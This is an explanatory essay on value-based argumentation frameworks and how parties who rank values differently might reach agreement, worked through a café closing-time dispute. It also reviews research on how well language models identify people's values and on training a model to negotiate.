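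People also prefer reasons that reflect well on them. One of Yun and colleagues' participants thought questionnaire answers go wrong because "you make yourself feel better". *How to build a campfire?* (2026) reports on a similar survey about the transition to new ways of heating homes, in which ideals such as togetherness and freedom of choice seemed to outweigh cost. Respondents may have meant it, but they could put togetherness first in a survey without giving anything up for it. In a negotiation, people may also hide an interest for fear that the other side will exploit it, which is one argument for having them confide in a neutral interviewer.

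### How accurately do language models read values?

Even an honest and accurate reason is of little use if the program mislabels it. Programs that negotiate in ordinary language have long estimated what the other side wants. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for this that range from simple frequency counts to models trained on unfinished conversations. These methods mostly estimate priorities, while the tests below concern values.

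Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked language models which of ten Schwartz values each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed. Across 20 models, the right value came first 68% of the time and among the top three 89% of the time; the best model, Gemma-4-26B, put it first 86% of the time. The models mistook universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) for benevolence (concern for people close to one) in 29.5% of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. A model might therefore read a union's demand for equal treatment of all workers as concern for its own members. Because such errors run mainly in one direction, they do not cancel out over many texts. *Value Faces* (2026) reports that 12 models largely agree on the order of a person's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but this does not show that the order is right, since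 the models may share the same errors.

The Russian texts were fairly clear examples, because the researchers kept only those that two other models had labelled the same way. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, used sentences from news articles and political manifestos, about half of which express no value at all. They scored models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the values present that it finds, averaged over 19 values. The best general-purpose model scored 0.241, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.314. Yeste and Rosso call the general-purpose models' scores a floor because they gave those models no worked examples. The general-purpose models also date from 2025 or earlier.

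*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a better result. A labeller built on GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on whether a value was present and 0.81 on whether the text supported or opposed it.

People often agree much less than that. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans labelled the values in social media posts. The average rank correlation between two people's labels for the same post was only 0.20, although this measure exaggerates small differences when a post expresses few values. GPT-4o's correlation with individual people was 0.17. It rose to 0.29 after training on posts that people had labelled alike, and to 0.33 when the model also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. For eight of the 19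 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A stronger model would not solve this, because two negotiators can read different values into the same sentence.

Yun and colleagues tested whether a language model could infer a person's overall values from conversation. Their 20 participants chatted for about a month with a program running on Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved like a friend and did not ask about values. A language model then filled in the Schwartz questionnaire for each person. Its value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own. It gave the same mark as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart of values based on their own answers.

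One error came from treating silence as indifference. A participant had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never talked about it. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) avoids this by using separate labels for values a text opposes and values it does not mention. A program interviewing Lena could also ask about values she had not mentioned. It would do better to ask before showing her its guess, because the participant in Yun and colleagues' study began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's explanation.

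## How do values decide which argument prevails?

Value-based argumentation supplies a rule for working out which arguments a person will accept. Even an accurate list of the person's values is not enough to show this, because arguments conflict, rest on different values, and sometimes reply to one another. The approach extends a simpler model, without values, that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

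Suppose a landlord and the tenant who runs a café on the ground floor are negotiating over its closing time. They have three arguments between them, listed here with the value that each promotes:

- A1: The café should close at ten so that the residents upstairs can sleep (health).
- A2: The café should stay open until midnight to keep its evening staff in work (livelihood).
- A3: A café that is open late keeps the street safe (safety).

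A1 and A2 attack each other, since the café cannot do both. A3 attacks A1 because it is a reason not to close early. Neither party has an argument against A3.

### Dung's model

Dung's *argumentation framework* is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* records which argument attacks which. The model ignores what the arguments are about. Four definitions determine which of them a person can reasonably hold together:

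- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member.
- A set *defends* an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of the set attacks that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

In the café case, {A1} is not admissible. A1 attacks A2 in return, but nothing in the set attacks A3. The set {A2, A3} is admissible because its members do not conflict and both attack A1, the only argument that attacks either of them. It is also the only preferred extension, so in Dung's model the café stays open.

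The landlord might object that he cares much more about his residents' sleep than about the street. The model cannot represent this preference, because every attack succeeds. Without A3, the model would not decide between A1 and A2, because {A1} and {A2} would both be preferred extensions. A *credulous* reasoner, who accepts any argument in at least one preferred extension, could accept either A1 or A2, while a *sceptical* reasoner, who accepts only arguments in all of them, would accept neither.

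### Letting the audience decide

Trevor Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) added values to Dung's model. In his example, two people debate whether to raise income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this to reward enterprise. Each can admit that the other has a good argument without withdrawing their own, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. Bench-Capon took this view of disagreement from the legal philosopher Chaim Perelman, who stressed that people address an argument to a particular *audience*, with its own values and ranking of them.

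*Value-based Argumentation*, a later survey by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, uses an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain why such disagreement can be rational. A question of fact has a right answer because our beliefs have to fit the one actual world. But when we decide what to do, we try to make the world fit our wishes, and people can reasonably wish for different things.

The fuller statement of the theory is Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). It defines a *value-based argumentation framework* (VAF) as a list of five items:

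VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

AR and *attacks* are the same as in Dung's model, except that no argument may attack itself. V is a set of values, *val* gives each argument one of those values, and P is the set of possible audiences, each with its own ranking. For a given audience, an argument A *defeats* an argument B if both of these conditions hold:

1. A attacks B.
2. The audience does not rank val(B) above val(A).

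An attack fails only if the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. It succeeds if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has not ranked the two values. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's definitions to the rest.

The audience can be a judge. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) discusses an 1805 New York case in which Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Hunters help farmers by killing foxes, which was a reason to protect Post. But if pursuit alone were enough for ownership, the courts would face many similar claims. The court found for Pierson, so in this model it ranked the clarity of the law above the values on Post's side. Bench-Capon and Atkinson inferred that ranking from the verdict, so the case illustrates the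 theory without testing it.

### The café under six rankings

Three values can be ranked in six ways.

| Ranking, highest first | Attacks that succeed | Accepted arguments | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, livelihood, safety | A1 on A2 | A1, A3 | Ten |
| Health, safety, livelihood | A1 on A2 | A1, A3 | Ten |
| Livelihood, health, safety | A2 on A1 | A2, A3 | Midnight |
| Livelihood, safety, health | A2 on A1, A3 on A1 | A2, A3 | Midnight |
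| Safety, health, livelihood | A1 on A2, A3 on A1 | A2, A3 | Midnight |
| Safety, livelihood, health | A2 on A1, A3 on A1 | A2, A3 | Midnight |

A1 prevails only if the landlord ranks health above both safety and livelihood. If he puts safety first, health second and livelihood last, A3 still defeats A1 and so removes the only attack on A2, even though he agrees that sleep matters more than jobs. A tenant who knew this ranking would do better to talk about safety on the street than about his staff's jobs.

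If health comes first, the landlord accepts both A1 and A3, although A3 attacks A1. He can admit that a late café makes the street safer and still think that sleep matters more. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) adds the rule that people should act only on *effective* arguments, meaning accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed. With health first, A1 is effective and A3 is not, so the café closes at ten. With safety first, health second and livelihood last, only A3 is effective, so the café stays open for street safety rather than jobs.

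An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, however that audience ranks the values. It is *subjectively acceptable* if only some audiences accept it, and *indefensible* if none does. A3 is objectively acceptable, and A1 and A2 are subjectively acceptable. The landlord and the tenant can therefore agree on A3 without agreeing about values, though this does not settle when the café should close.

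A3 is objectively acceptable because nothing attacks it, but an argument can also be objectively acceptable when others attack it, as in a legal puzzle that Bench-Capon analyses. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of another diabetic, Carla, to save his life. One objection is that he has infringed her property rights. The legal theorist Jules Coleman replied that he has not infringed them if he compensates her. George Christie answered that nobody should die of poverty, so Hal could take the insulin even if he could not pay, and therefore doesn't have to pay if he can.

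In Dung's model, Christie's argument defeats the reply about compensation. The property objection then stands, and Hal may not take the insulin, the opposite of what Christie wanted. Assigning values to the arguments avoids this result. Hal's justification and Christie's argument both promote life, while the objection and the reply about compensation both promote property. If life ranks higher, the property objection does not defeat Hal's justification. If property ranks higher, Christie's argument does not defeat the reply about compensation, which then defeats the objection. Hal may take the insulin under either ranking, and audiences that rank the values differently disagree only about whether he has to pay.

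Values can also defeat a plan that Dung's model accepts. Suppose a plan faces an objection based on health, which only a livelihood argument answers, and an objection based on livelihood, which only a health argument answers. In Dung's model, both answers succeed and the plan stands. In a VAF that contains only these two values, the objection based on the higher-ranked value always survives, so no audience accepts the plan.

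### When does a ranking give exactly one answer?

Bench-Capon proved that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty, if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Bench-Capon and colleagues state explicitly that the audience must also have ranked all the values. In a cycle with two or more values, at least one argument must then attack another with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once no cycles remain, one can accept every argument that nothing attacks, discard the arguments these defeat, and repeat until no arguments are left.

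Any complete ranking of the values breaks the cycle between A1 and A2, because they have different values, but no ranking can break a cycle between arguments that share a value. Suppose the tenant adds that nurses coming off a late shift need a hot meal. This argument and A1 attack each other, and because both promote health, both attacks succeed for every audience. If the landlord puts health first, he now has two preferred extensions. In one the café closes at ten, and in the other it stays open for the nurses.

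Bench-Capon regards a cycle within one value as a sign of flawed reasoning. A cycle with an odd number of arguments resembles a paradox, because nobody can consistently accept any of them. A cycle with an even number is a dilemma, which he thinks people should resolve before they argue about what to do. This condition is hard to meet in a negotiation, where both sides may well appeal to the same value on behalf of different people. A later version of the insulin case, by Bench-Capon and colleagues, treats Hal's life and Carla's life as separate values. The landlord could separate the residents' health from the nurses' in the same way, but he would then have to say whose comes first.

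Bench-Capon and Atkinson give an example in which they travel to Paris together. Bench-Capon most wants to avoid the boredom of travelling alone. Going together by train or by plane would achieve this, so he has two preferred extensions. He could break the tie by choosing the plane, because it is faster and he values speed above comfort. To do so, he has to consider more than the single value that the framework gives each argument.

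### Facts come first

Some arguments concern facts. Suppose the tenant has measured the noise and found that nobody upstairs can hear the café. This finding attacks A1, and the landlord should not be able to dismiss it by ranking health above truth. Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as an extra value that every audience must rank first, so the tenant's measurement defeats A1 however highly the landlord ranks health.

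The landlord may reply with his own measurement from a busier night. The two factual arguments attack each other and have the same value, so ranking the values cannot decide between them. If health comes first among the other values, there are again two preferred extensions, one for each measurement. Under the other four rankings, A2 or A3 defeats A1 whichever measurement is accepted. The parties would therefore need an acoustic engineer only if the landlord puts health first.

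When facts are disputed, Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded believe whichever measurement suits him. An argument is sure to convince a determined opponent only if it holds under every ranking of values and every way of settling the disputed facts.

### How hard is it to check every ranking?

Given one complete ranking of the values, a computer can find the accepted arguments in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. This is much easier than in Dung's model, where deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete. A computer can check a solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

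The problem becomes hard again when the ranking of values is unknown. Five values can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. Bench-Capon and colleagues proved that deciding whether some ranking makes an argument acceptable is also NP-complete. Deciding whether every ranking does so is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into arguments. Each puzzle has statements that can be true or false and a list of conditions they must meet together. For each statement, the proof sets up a cycle of four arguments that alternate between two values. Ranking one value above the other corresponds to making the statement true, and the reverse ranking corresponds to making it false. A target argument is acceptable under some ranking exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for deciding subjective acceptance would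 also solve all such puzzles quickly.

These results describe the worst case. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, and with two values there are only two rankings to check. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that Paul Dunne identified a large class of frameworks in which both questions can be answered quickly, by looking at which values come into conflict. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) continues the search for structural restrictions on VAFs that make the problems tractable.

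Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast method that takes the complete set of arguments someone accepts and either finds a ranking of values that explains it or shows that there is none. Suppose the landlord accepts A1 and A3 but not A2. Since A3 attacks A1 and he accepts both, he must rank health above safety. He rejects A2, and A1 is the only accepted argument that attacks it, so the method also ranks health above livelihood. It leaves the order of safety and livelihood open. If he accepted A1 and A2 together, he would have to rank health both above and below livelihood, so no ranking would fit.

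### Rankings that take shape during a debate

The landlord may not know how he ranks health and safety until someone asks. Bench-Capon and colleagues follow Searle in thinking that preferences are usually a product of reasoning about what to do, and so cannot be its starting point. In their procedure, a person begins by sorting the arguments into those he wants to keep, those he refuses to accept and those he is willing to use if necessary. An opponent then attacks the arguments he wants to keep. He can respond in four ways, which he tries in this order:

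1. Add an optional argument that defeats the attacking one without any new ranking of values.
2. Declare that the value of the argument under attack ranks above the attacker's value.
3. Add an optional argument and declare that its value ranks above the attacker's.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with arguments he already holds, and declare whatever rankings are needed to remove the conflict.

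The order lets him put off commitments that might restrict his later replies. His declarations must be consistent with each other. If he runs out of replies, no ranking can support everything he wanted to keep.

Suppose the landlord wants to keep A1 and the tenant raises A3. If the landlord has no other argument, he has to declare that health ranks above safety. For the rest of the debate, he cannot use a safety argument to defeat one based on health. This requirement distinguishes VAFs from an earlier approach by Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol, in which people rank individual arguments. In that approach, the landlord could prefer A1 to A3 without committing himself on other arguments about health or safety.

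The landlord might instead reply that better street lighting would keep the street safe without the café. This argument also promotes safety, so it defeats A3 for every audience, and he need not rank health above safety. A3, which was objectively acceptable, becomes indefensible. A1 becomes acceptable under all three rankings that put health above livelihood, including the one that puts safety first. Whether an argument is objectively acceptable therefore depends on which arguments people have thought of so far.

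The procedure would not yet require the landlord to rank health against livelihood, because A1 attacks A2 in return. This counterattack is enough to defend his position but not to persuade a tenant who puts livelihood first.

Bench-Capon and colleagues also apply the procedure to Coleman and Christie in the case where Hal has no money. Coleman thinks Hal should leave the insulin alone, and to defend this he has to rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. Christie thinks Hal may take it, and has to rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men differ over whose interests to favour. But the two rankings are compatible, and the positions also differ on a fact. Coleman's includes the claim that Carla has no money, while Christie's includes the claim that she has some and can replace the insulin herself. Finding out whether Carla has money might therefore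 resolve part of the apparent conflict of values.

The procedure starts from the conclusions a person wants and finds a ranking of values that would justify them, so the result may be a rationalization. The person may not have held that ranking before and might not stand by it in another dispute. The ranking is still useful to the other side, who can test it on a different case.

A landlord who only declares that health outranks safety has given no reason for that ranking. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe an extension by Sanjay Modgil in which arguments can attack attacks as well as other arguments. The landlord could then argue that lost sleep harms the residents every night, whereas crime on the street is rare. This argument would attack A3's attack on A1, and the tenant could reply to it like any other argument.

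### Where an argument gets its value

So far the values have simply come with the arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign them with an *argument scheme* for practical reasoning, which Katie Atkinson and colleagues developed from 2004. Earlier schemes went straight from a goal to an action. In one of their examples, a man has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train will get him there, so he decides to catch it. This does not explain why he wants to be in London, or how to choose if there is also an earlier train. The new scheme has five parts, which the tenant could fill in as follows:

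- Circumstances: the café takes much of its money after ten.
- Action: it stays open until midnight.
- New circumstances: the late trade continues.
- Goal: the evening staff keep their jobs.
- Value: livelihood.

The scheme has 17 *critical questions*, each of which suggests a way to attack the argument. Some are easy to apply to the café.

| Critical question | Possible challenge to the tenant |
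|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | Hardly anyone comes in after ten. |
| Will the action achieve the goal? | The late takings do not cover the wages. |
| Is there another way to achieve the goal? | The evening staff could work a breakfast shift. |
| Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? | The noise keeps the residents awake. |
| Could other people's actions change the result? | A rival café could take the late trade. |

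The challenge about noise leads to A1, and whether it succeeds depends on how the audience ranks health and livelihood. Asking the landlord the same question leads to A3, because closing at ten leaves the street empty. The challenge about takings is factual, so if it is true, it succeeds for every audience. Proposing the breakfast shift offers another way to keep jobs without disputing that they matter. Someone who works through the questions can therefore find out whether a disagreement is about values.

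Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe Parmenides, an online forum that uses the scheme in this way. It presents the case for a government policy, and members of the public say which parts they reject. They do not need to know the scheme, but the organisers can see whether most objections concern the facts, the consequences or the value. The developers have tried it on the 2003 war in Iraq, speed cameras and a ban on fox hunting.

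### Several values in one argument

The function *val* gives each argument exactly one value, but the tenant might prefer to make a single argument that staying open keeps his staff in work and the street safe. If the landlord ranks safety above health and health above livelihood, it is unclear whether the combined argument defeats A1. One solution is to split the argument into A2 and A3, as in the café example.

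Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, instead let each value have a set of arguments that promote it, so an argument can appear under several values or none. They then have to say what it means to prefer one value to another. For health and livelihood, they distinguish three possibilities:

- Every health argument ranks above every livelihood argument.
- At least one health argument ranks above every livelihood argument.
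- Every health argument ranks above at least one livelihood argument.

Such statements rarely determine the place of every argument, so Kaci and van der Torre fill the gaps with a default. An optimistic default puts each argument as high as the statements allow, and a pessimistic one puts it as low. The choice of default can change the outcome. If the landlord has said only that he prefers health to livelihood, the optimistic default puts A3 level with A1, so A3 defeats A1 and the café stays open. The pessimistic default puts A3 below A1, so A3's attack fails and the café closes at ten. In practice it would be better to ask the landlord about safety.

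The repair is limited, because Kaci and van der Torre consider one audience at a time and do not extend objective and subjective acceptance to their framework. Their framework also does not add values up. In an ordinary VAF, a landlord who puts health first will reject any number of arguments from jobs and safety, even if he thinks together they matter more than an hour's sleep. Visser's lexicographic ranking of houses had the same limitation.

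### Degrees and hidden premises

A VAF records which value an argument promotes but not by how much. The formal version of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme marks each change from one state to another as promoting a value, demoting it or leaving it unchanged. It would mark closing at ten and closing at six in the evening the same way, as promoting health.

In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024), each person gives a proposition a weight for each value and sets a minimum weight for that value. A proposition passes the person's filter only if it reaches the minimum on every value they are not indifferent to. If the landlord assesses closing times only for health, the tenant assesses them only for livelihood, and both set a minimum of 2, a proposed closing time passes the landlord's filter only if its weight for health is at least 2, and the tenant's only if its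 weight for livelihood is at least 2.

| Closing time | Landlord's weight for health | Tenant's weight for livelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 3 | 1 |
| Eleven | 2 | 2 |
| Midnight | 1 | 3 |

Only eleven o'clock passes both filters. An ordinary VAF with A1, A2 and A3 could not have produced this answer, though someone still had to include eleven among the options. The minimums do not allow trade-offs between values either. If midnight falls short on health, no gain on another value will get it through the landlord's filter.

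Wallner and colleagues mainly aim to apply values to the parts of an argument. In Dung's model and in a VAF, an argument has no parts, so a landlord who rejects A2 cannot show which of its premises he rejects. Wallner and colleagues use ASPIC+, an established framework for building arguments from premises and rules, and let a person's values determine which premises and rules that person is willing to argue from. In their example, someone can admit that killing half of humanity would prevent overpopulation and still refuse to treat this as a legitimate argument for doing it. The values can also stay private, as they often do in negotiations, because the other side sees only the resulting arguments.

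If a premise fails a person's filter, the framework removes it and adds its negation. This is reasonable for a premise such as "the café may stay open until midnight", but for "the noise keeps people awake" it would be wishful thinking, which Bench-Capon put facts first to rule out. Wallner and colleagues exempt premises classified as axioms, so anyone using their framework has to list the agreed facts as axioms.

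In his bachelor's thesis, *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, Jeromela (2019) also tried to add structure, by attaching values to the logical formulas that express what arguments claim. He could analyse a moral dilemma about self-driving cars with Dung's model and with a VAF, but not with his own framework, because propositional logic could not express the dilemma.

Examining the structure of the arguments also shows how fragile an agreement can be. In one of Wallner and colleagues' examples, two people accept the same conclusion but have no shared defence of it. When they face the same objection, each answers with a premise that the other rejects because of their values.

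## Can parties who rank values differently reach agreement?

A VAF shows what each audience should accept, but two audiences can reach opposite conclusions from the same arguments. Suppose the café's landlord ranks health first, safety second and livelihood last, while the tenant ranks them in reverse order. The landlord accepts A1, the argument for closing at ten, and the tenant accepts A2, the argument for staying open until midnight. Both accept A3, that a late café keeps the street safe, but this doesn't settle the closing time. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines degrees of agreement in a VAF relative to a topic, which is a chosen set of arguments. The landlord and the tenant agree completely if the topic is A3, and not at all if it is A1 and A2.

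Parties who rank values differently could look for other arguments that both rankings support, or one could persuade the other to change their ranking. Both are persuasion, because someone accepts an argument they used to reject. The parties could also combine their rankings by a rule, or look for a new option that serves both sides' values, such as health and livelihood. These are closer to bargaining, because each party can agree to the result and still think the other's priorities are wrong.

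### Arguments that both rankings support

*Agreeing to Differ* (Bench-Capon, 2002) shows that people with opposite rankings can accept the same arguments even when every argument is under attack. Its example is four arguments in a ring, each attacking the next. Suppose the landlord proposes that the café close on Mondays and serve lunch on Saturdays instead.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
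| B1: A quiet Monday night would do the residents more good than a quiet Saturday lunchtime. | Health | B2 |
| B2: A Saturday lunch service would disturb the residents' rest. | Health | B3 |
| B3: The staff would earn more on Saturday than they lose on Monday. | Livelihood | B4 |
| B4: Closing on Mondays would cost the staff a shift. | Livelihood | B1 |

The landlord ranks health above livelihood, so for him B4's attack on B1 fails. B1 then defeats B2, and he can accept B3 as well as B1. The tenant ranks livelihood above health, so for him B2's attack on B3 fails. B3 then defeats B4, and he too accepts B1 and B3, the two arguments for the plan. They agree because a health argument answers the health objection and a livelihood argument answers the livelihood objection. If the values alternated around the ring, the two men would accept opposite pairs of arguments.

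This settles Mondays but not the other nights. For those, the tenant could try to restate A3 as the health argument that residents who walk home along an empty street may get hurt. A1 also promotes health, so the new argument defeats it under any ranking, and the landlord would have to accept midnight unless he found a reply. Bench-Capon thinks the tenant can use this argument sincerely even if he doesn't care much about it, because he has his own grounds for believing in the midnight closing.

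Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh looked for signs that such appeals work. They used discussions from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster awards a "delta" to a commenter who changes the poster's mind. The researchers sampled 135 posts on which some commenters had earned a delta and others had not. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the values in each comment, and measured how far poster and commenter differed on the values both had expressed.

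Commenters were less likely to succeed if their values still differed from the poster's over the conversation as a whole. The odds of a delta were about 32% lower for each standard deviation of difference (a coefficient of −0.38). The difference in the opening exchange did not significantly predict success. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh see this as a sign that successful commenters gradually bring out the values that matter to the poster. In a separate sample of 704 commenters, the odds were about 8% lower for each standard deviation of difference between the commenter's usual values and the poster's.

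These are correlations, because the commenters chose how to argue. The measure for the whole conversation includes the poster's own comments, and a poster who is being persuaded may start to echo the commenter's values, so persuasion may be causing the alignment. The successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments against 2.6, and the analysis did not adjust for length. The posters had also invited others to change their minds, which the landlord has not done.

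Experiments give better evidence of cause. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh cite work by Jan Voelkel and Robb Willer, who found that conservatives and moderates gave a progressive economic platform more support when it appealed to patriotism, family or tradition. They also cite a finding by Matthew Feinberg and Willer that people rarely frame arguments this way unprompted, even when offered a cash prize for being persuasive.

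### Getting someone to change his ranking

Bench-Capon also describes a dialogue game in which one player defends a claim and the other challenges it. Only the challenger may declare how he ranks the values, because the defender has to persuade him. If the challenger is about to lose, he can declare whatever ranking defeats the claim, as long as his declarations are consistent.

The challenger has less freedom if he also has claims to defend. Suppose the landlord keeps a bright lamp on over the entrance all night, and some residents complain that it keeps them awake. To defend the lamp on grounds of safety, he has to rank safety above health. A3 then defeats A1, and he has to let the café stay open. He could avoid this by giving up the lamp or finding another argument for it.

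In what Bench-Capon calls *mutual persuasion*, each side has to accept the other's claim to save its own. His example is the diabetic Hal, who took Carla's insulin, with the added objection that Hal endangered Carla's life. One person says that Hal had a right to the insulin, and another says that he must pay for it. The first can answer the objection only by saying that Hal will compensate Carla. That reply promotes property, so it succeeds only if property ranks above life. The second person needs the same ranking to defend compensation against Christie's argument that nobody should die of poverty, and both claims stand under that ranking.

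A negotiator can start with an uncontroversial case and then show the other side that its answer commits it to more than it expected. But the landlord may reply that a lamp disturbs people's sleep less than a café does. An ordinary value-based argumentation framework (VAF) cannot represent that difference, so the inconsistency may lie in the model rather than in his views.

### Combining the rankings by a rule

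If the parties can't persuade each other, they could use a rule to decide. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares two approaches. One combines people's rankings into a collective ranking and uses it to work out which attacks succeed. The other ignores the rankings and combines the attacks that each person considers successful.

The main example for rankings is the *Borda count*, which gives a value one point for every value below it in each person's ranking. In the café case, health gets two points from the landlord and none from the tenant, livelihood gets the reverse, and safety gets one from each. All three tie, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the rule puts health first, the café closes at ten. Otherwise it stays open until midnight. Both men can work this out beforehand, so they would just argue about the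 tie-breaking rule instead.

A third party can break the deadlock. If a residents' association ranks safety first, health second and livelihood last, safety gets four points, health three and livelihood two. A3 then defeats A1, and the café stays open.

Combining the parties' attacks directly can produce a result that makes no sense. The landlord thinks that only A1's attack on A2 succeeds. The tenant thinks that both attacks on A1 succeed, but not A1's attack on A2. They agree on no attacks, so if they keep only shared ones, they have to accept both closing times. If they keep every attack that at least one of them recognises, A1 and A2 defeat each other. No complete ranking gives that result, because every complete ranking puts either health or livelihood higher.

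Lisowski and colleagues prove that the problem affects every *quota rule*, which keeps an attack if a set share of people recognise it. For example, suppose three arguments with different values attack one another in a ring, and three people each recognise a different one of the three attacks. Two of the three people reject each attack, so majority rule rejects them all. No single ranking could reject all three, because it would have to put each value above the previous one all the way round the ring.

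They obtain a broader result from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting. With three or more values, no general rule for combining attacks can meet all of these conditions:

- Some ranking of the values justifies the result.
- The result includes any attack that everyone recognises.
- Whether it includes an attack depends only on who recognises that attack.
- No one person always gets their way.

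Combining the rankings guarantees that a ranking justifies the result, but the result can depend on preferences that don't affect which arguments a party accepts. As long as the landlord puts health first, he recognises the same attacks and accepts the same arguments whether safety or livelihood comes second. Suppose he puts safety second and ties go to health, so the café closes at ten. If he had put livelihood second, livelihood would have got three Borda points, health two and safety one, and the café would have stayed open until midnight. He would then have a motive to misreport his second choice.

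Lisowski and colleagues prove that every rule for combining rankings that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator has this defect. There are exceptions when the framework has at most two values, or when every pair of values has arguments that attack each other. They also propose a mixed method that assigns each person a ranking consistent with the attacks that person recognises, then combines these rankings.

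| What the rule combines | Does some ranking always justify the result? | Do the same recognised attacks always give the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, by quota | No | Yes |
| Rankings, for example by Borda count | Yes | No, apart from the exceptions |
| Rankings fitted to the attacks | Yes | Yes, if the framework and the way of fitting rankings are fixed |

The mixed method also keeps several good properties of the rule it uses for rankings. If that rule treats everyone alike and respects unanimous preferences, so does the method. But when more than one ranking fits a person, somebody has to choose between them, and in the café example that choice can decide the closing time.

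A rule gives the landlord no new reason to think that jobs matter more than sleep. If he agrees to follow one, he does so because he prefers its likely results to a continued dispute, so agreeing on the rule is itself a bargain.

### An option that serves both top values

Suppose the noise comes mainly from the café's terrace. The tenant could offer to close the terrace at ten and keep the indoor room open until midnight. The argument that this would let the residents sleep attacks A1 and also promotes health, so it defeats A1 for both men. Both can then accept A2 and A3 without changing their rankings.

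The landlord still needs persuading that a closed terrace is quiet enough, which is a question of fact. After that, the landlord and tenant have to bargain over the cost. If the tenant makes a third of his late takings on the terrace, he may ask for a lower rent in return, but their values don't determine how much lower it should be.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) tried to train a language model to find such plans. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, took the opposing roles and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. The researchers instructed each copy to pursue its own objective but also to take account of the other's.

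GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two copies had reached a concrete agreement, then scored the final plan from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training made it more likely to talk as it had in the negotiations that scored above the average of the eight.

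During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers then tested the model on 100 new conflicts with GPT-5.2 as the judge, leaving out comparisons where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on how the models generated their text. Another version, trained for collective agency without negotiating, won only 40% to 42% of its comparisons with the original, so training for good values alone had apparently made it worse at resolving conflicts.

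In one test case, a client tells a therapist about a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed that the therapist encourage the client to confess voluntarily to the authorities. This serves both values if the client agrees, but if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

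The scoring rewarded agreement itself, so the model may have learned to give way sooner. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement could mean premature compromise. They did not measure how well the plans met each persona's objective or have people judge them. They also did not test whether the gains came from negotiating or from practising on dilemmas. The personas had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike a tenant who gives up his terrace.

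### Values that people refuse to trade

The tenant might offer each resident $100 a month to put up with the noise. Some would take it, but others might find the offer insulting. In a VAF, an argument from a lower-ranked value simply fails, but in a real dispute over some values, making that argument can add to the conflict.

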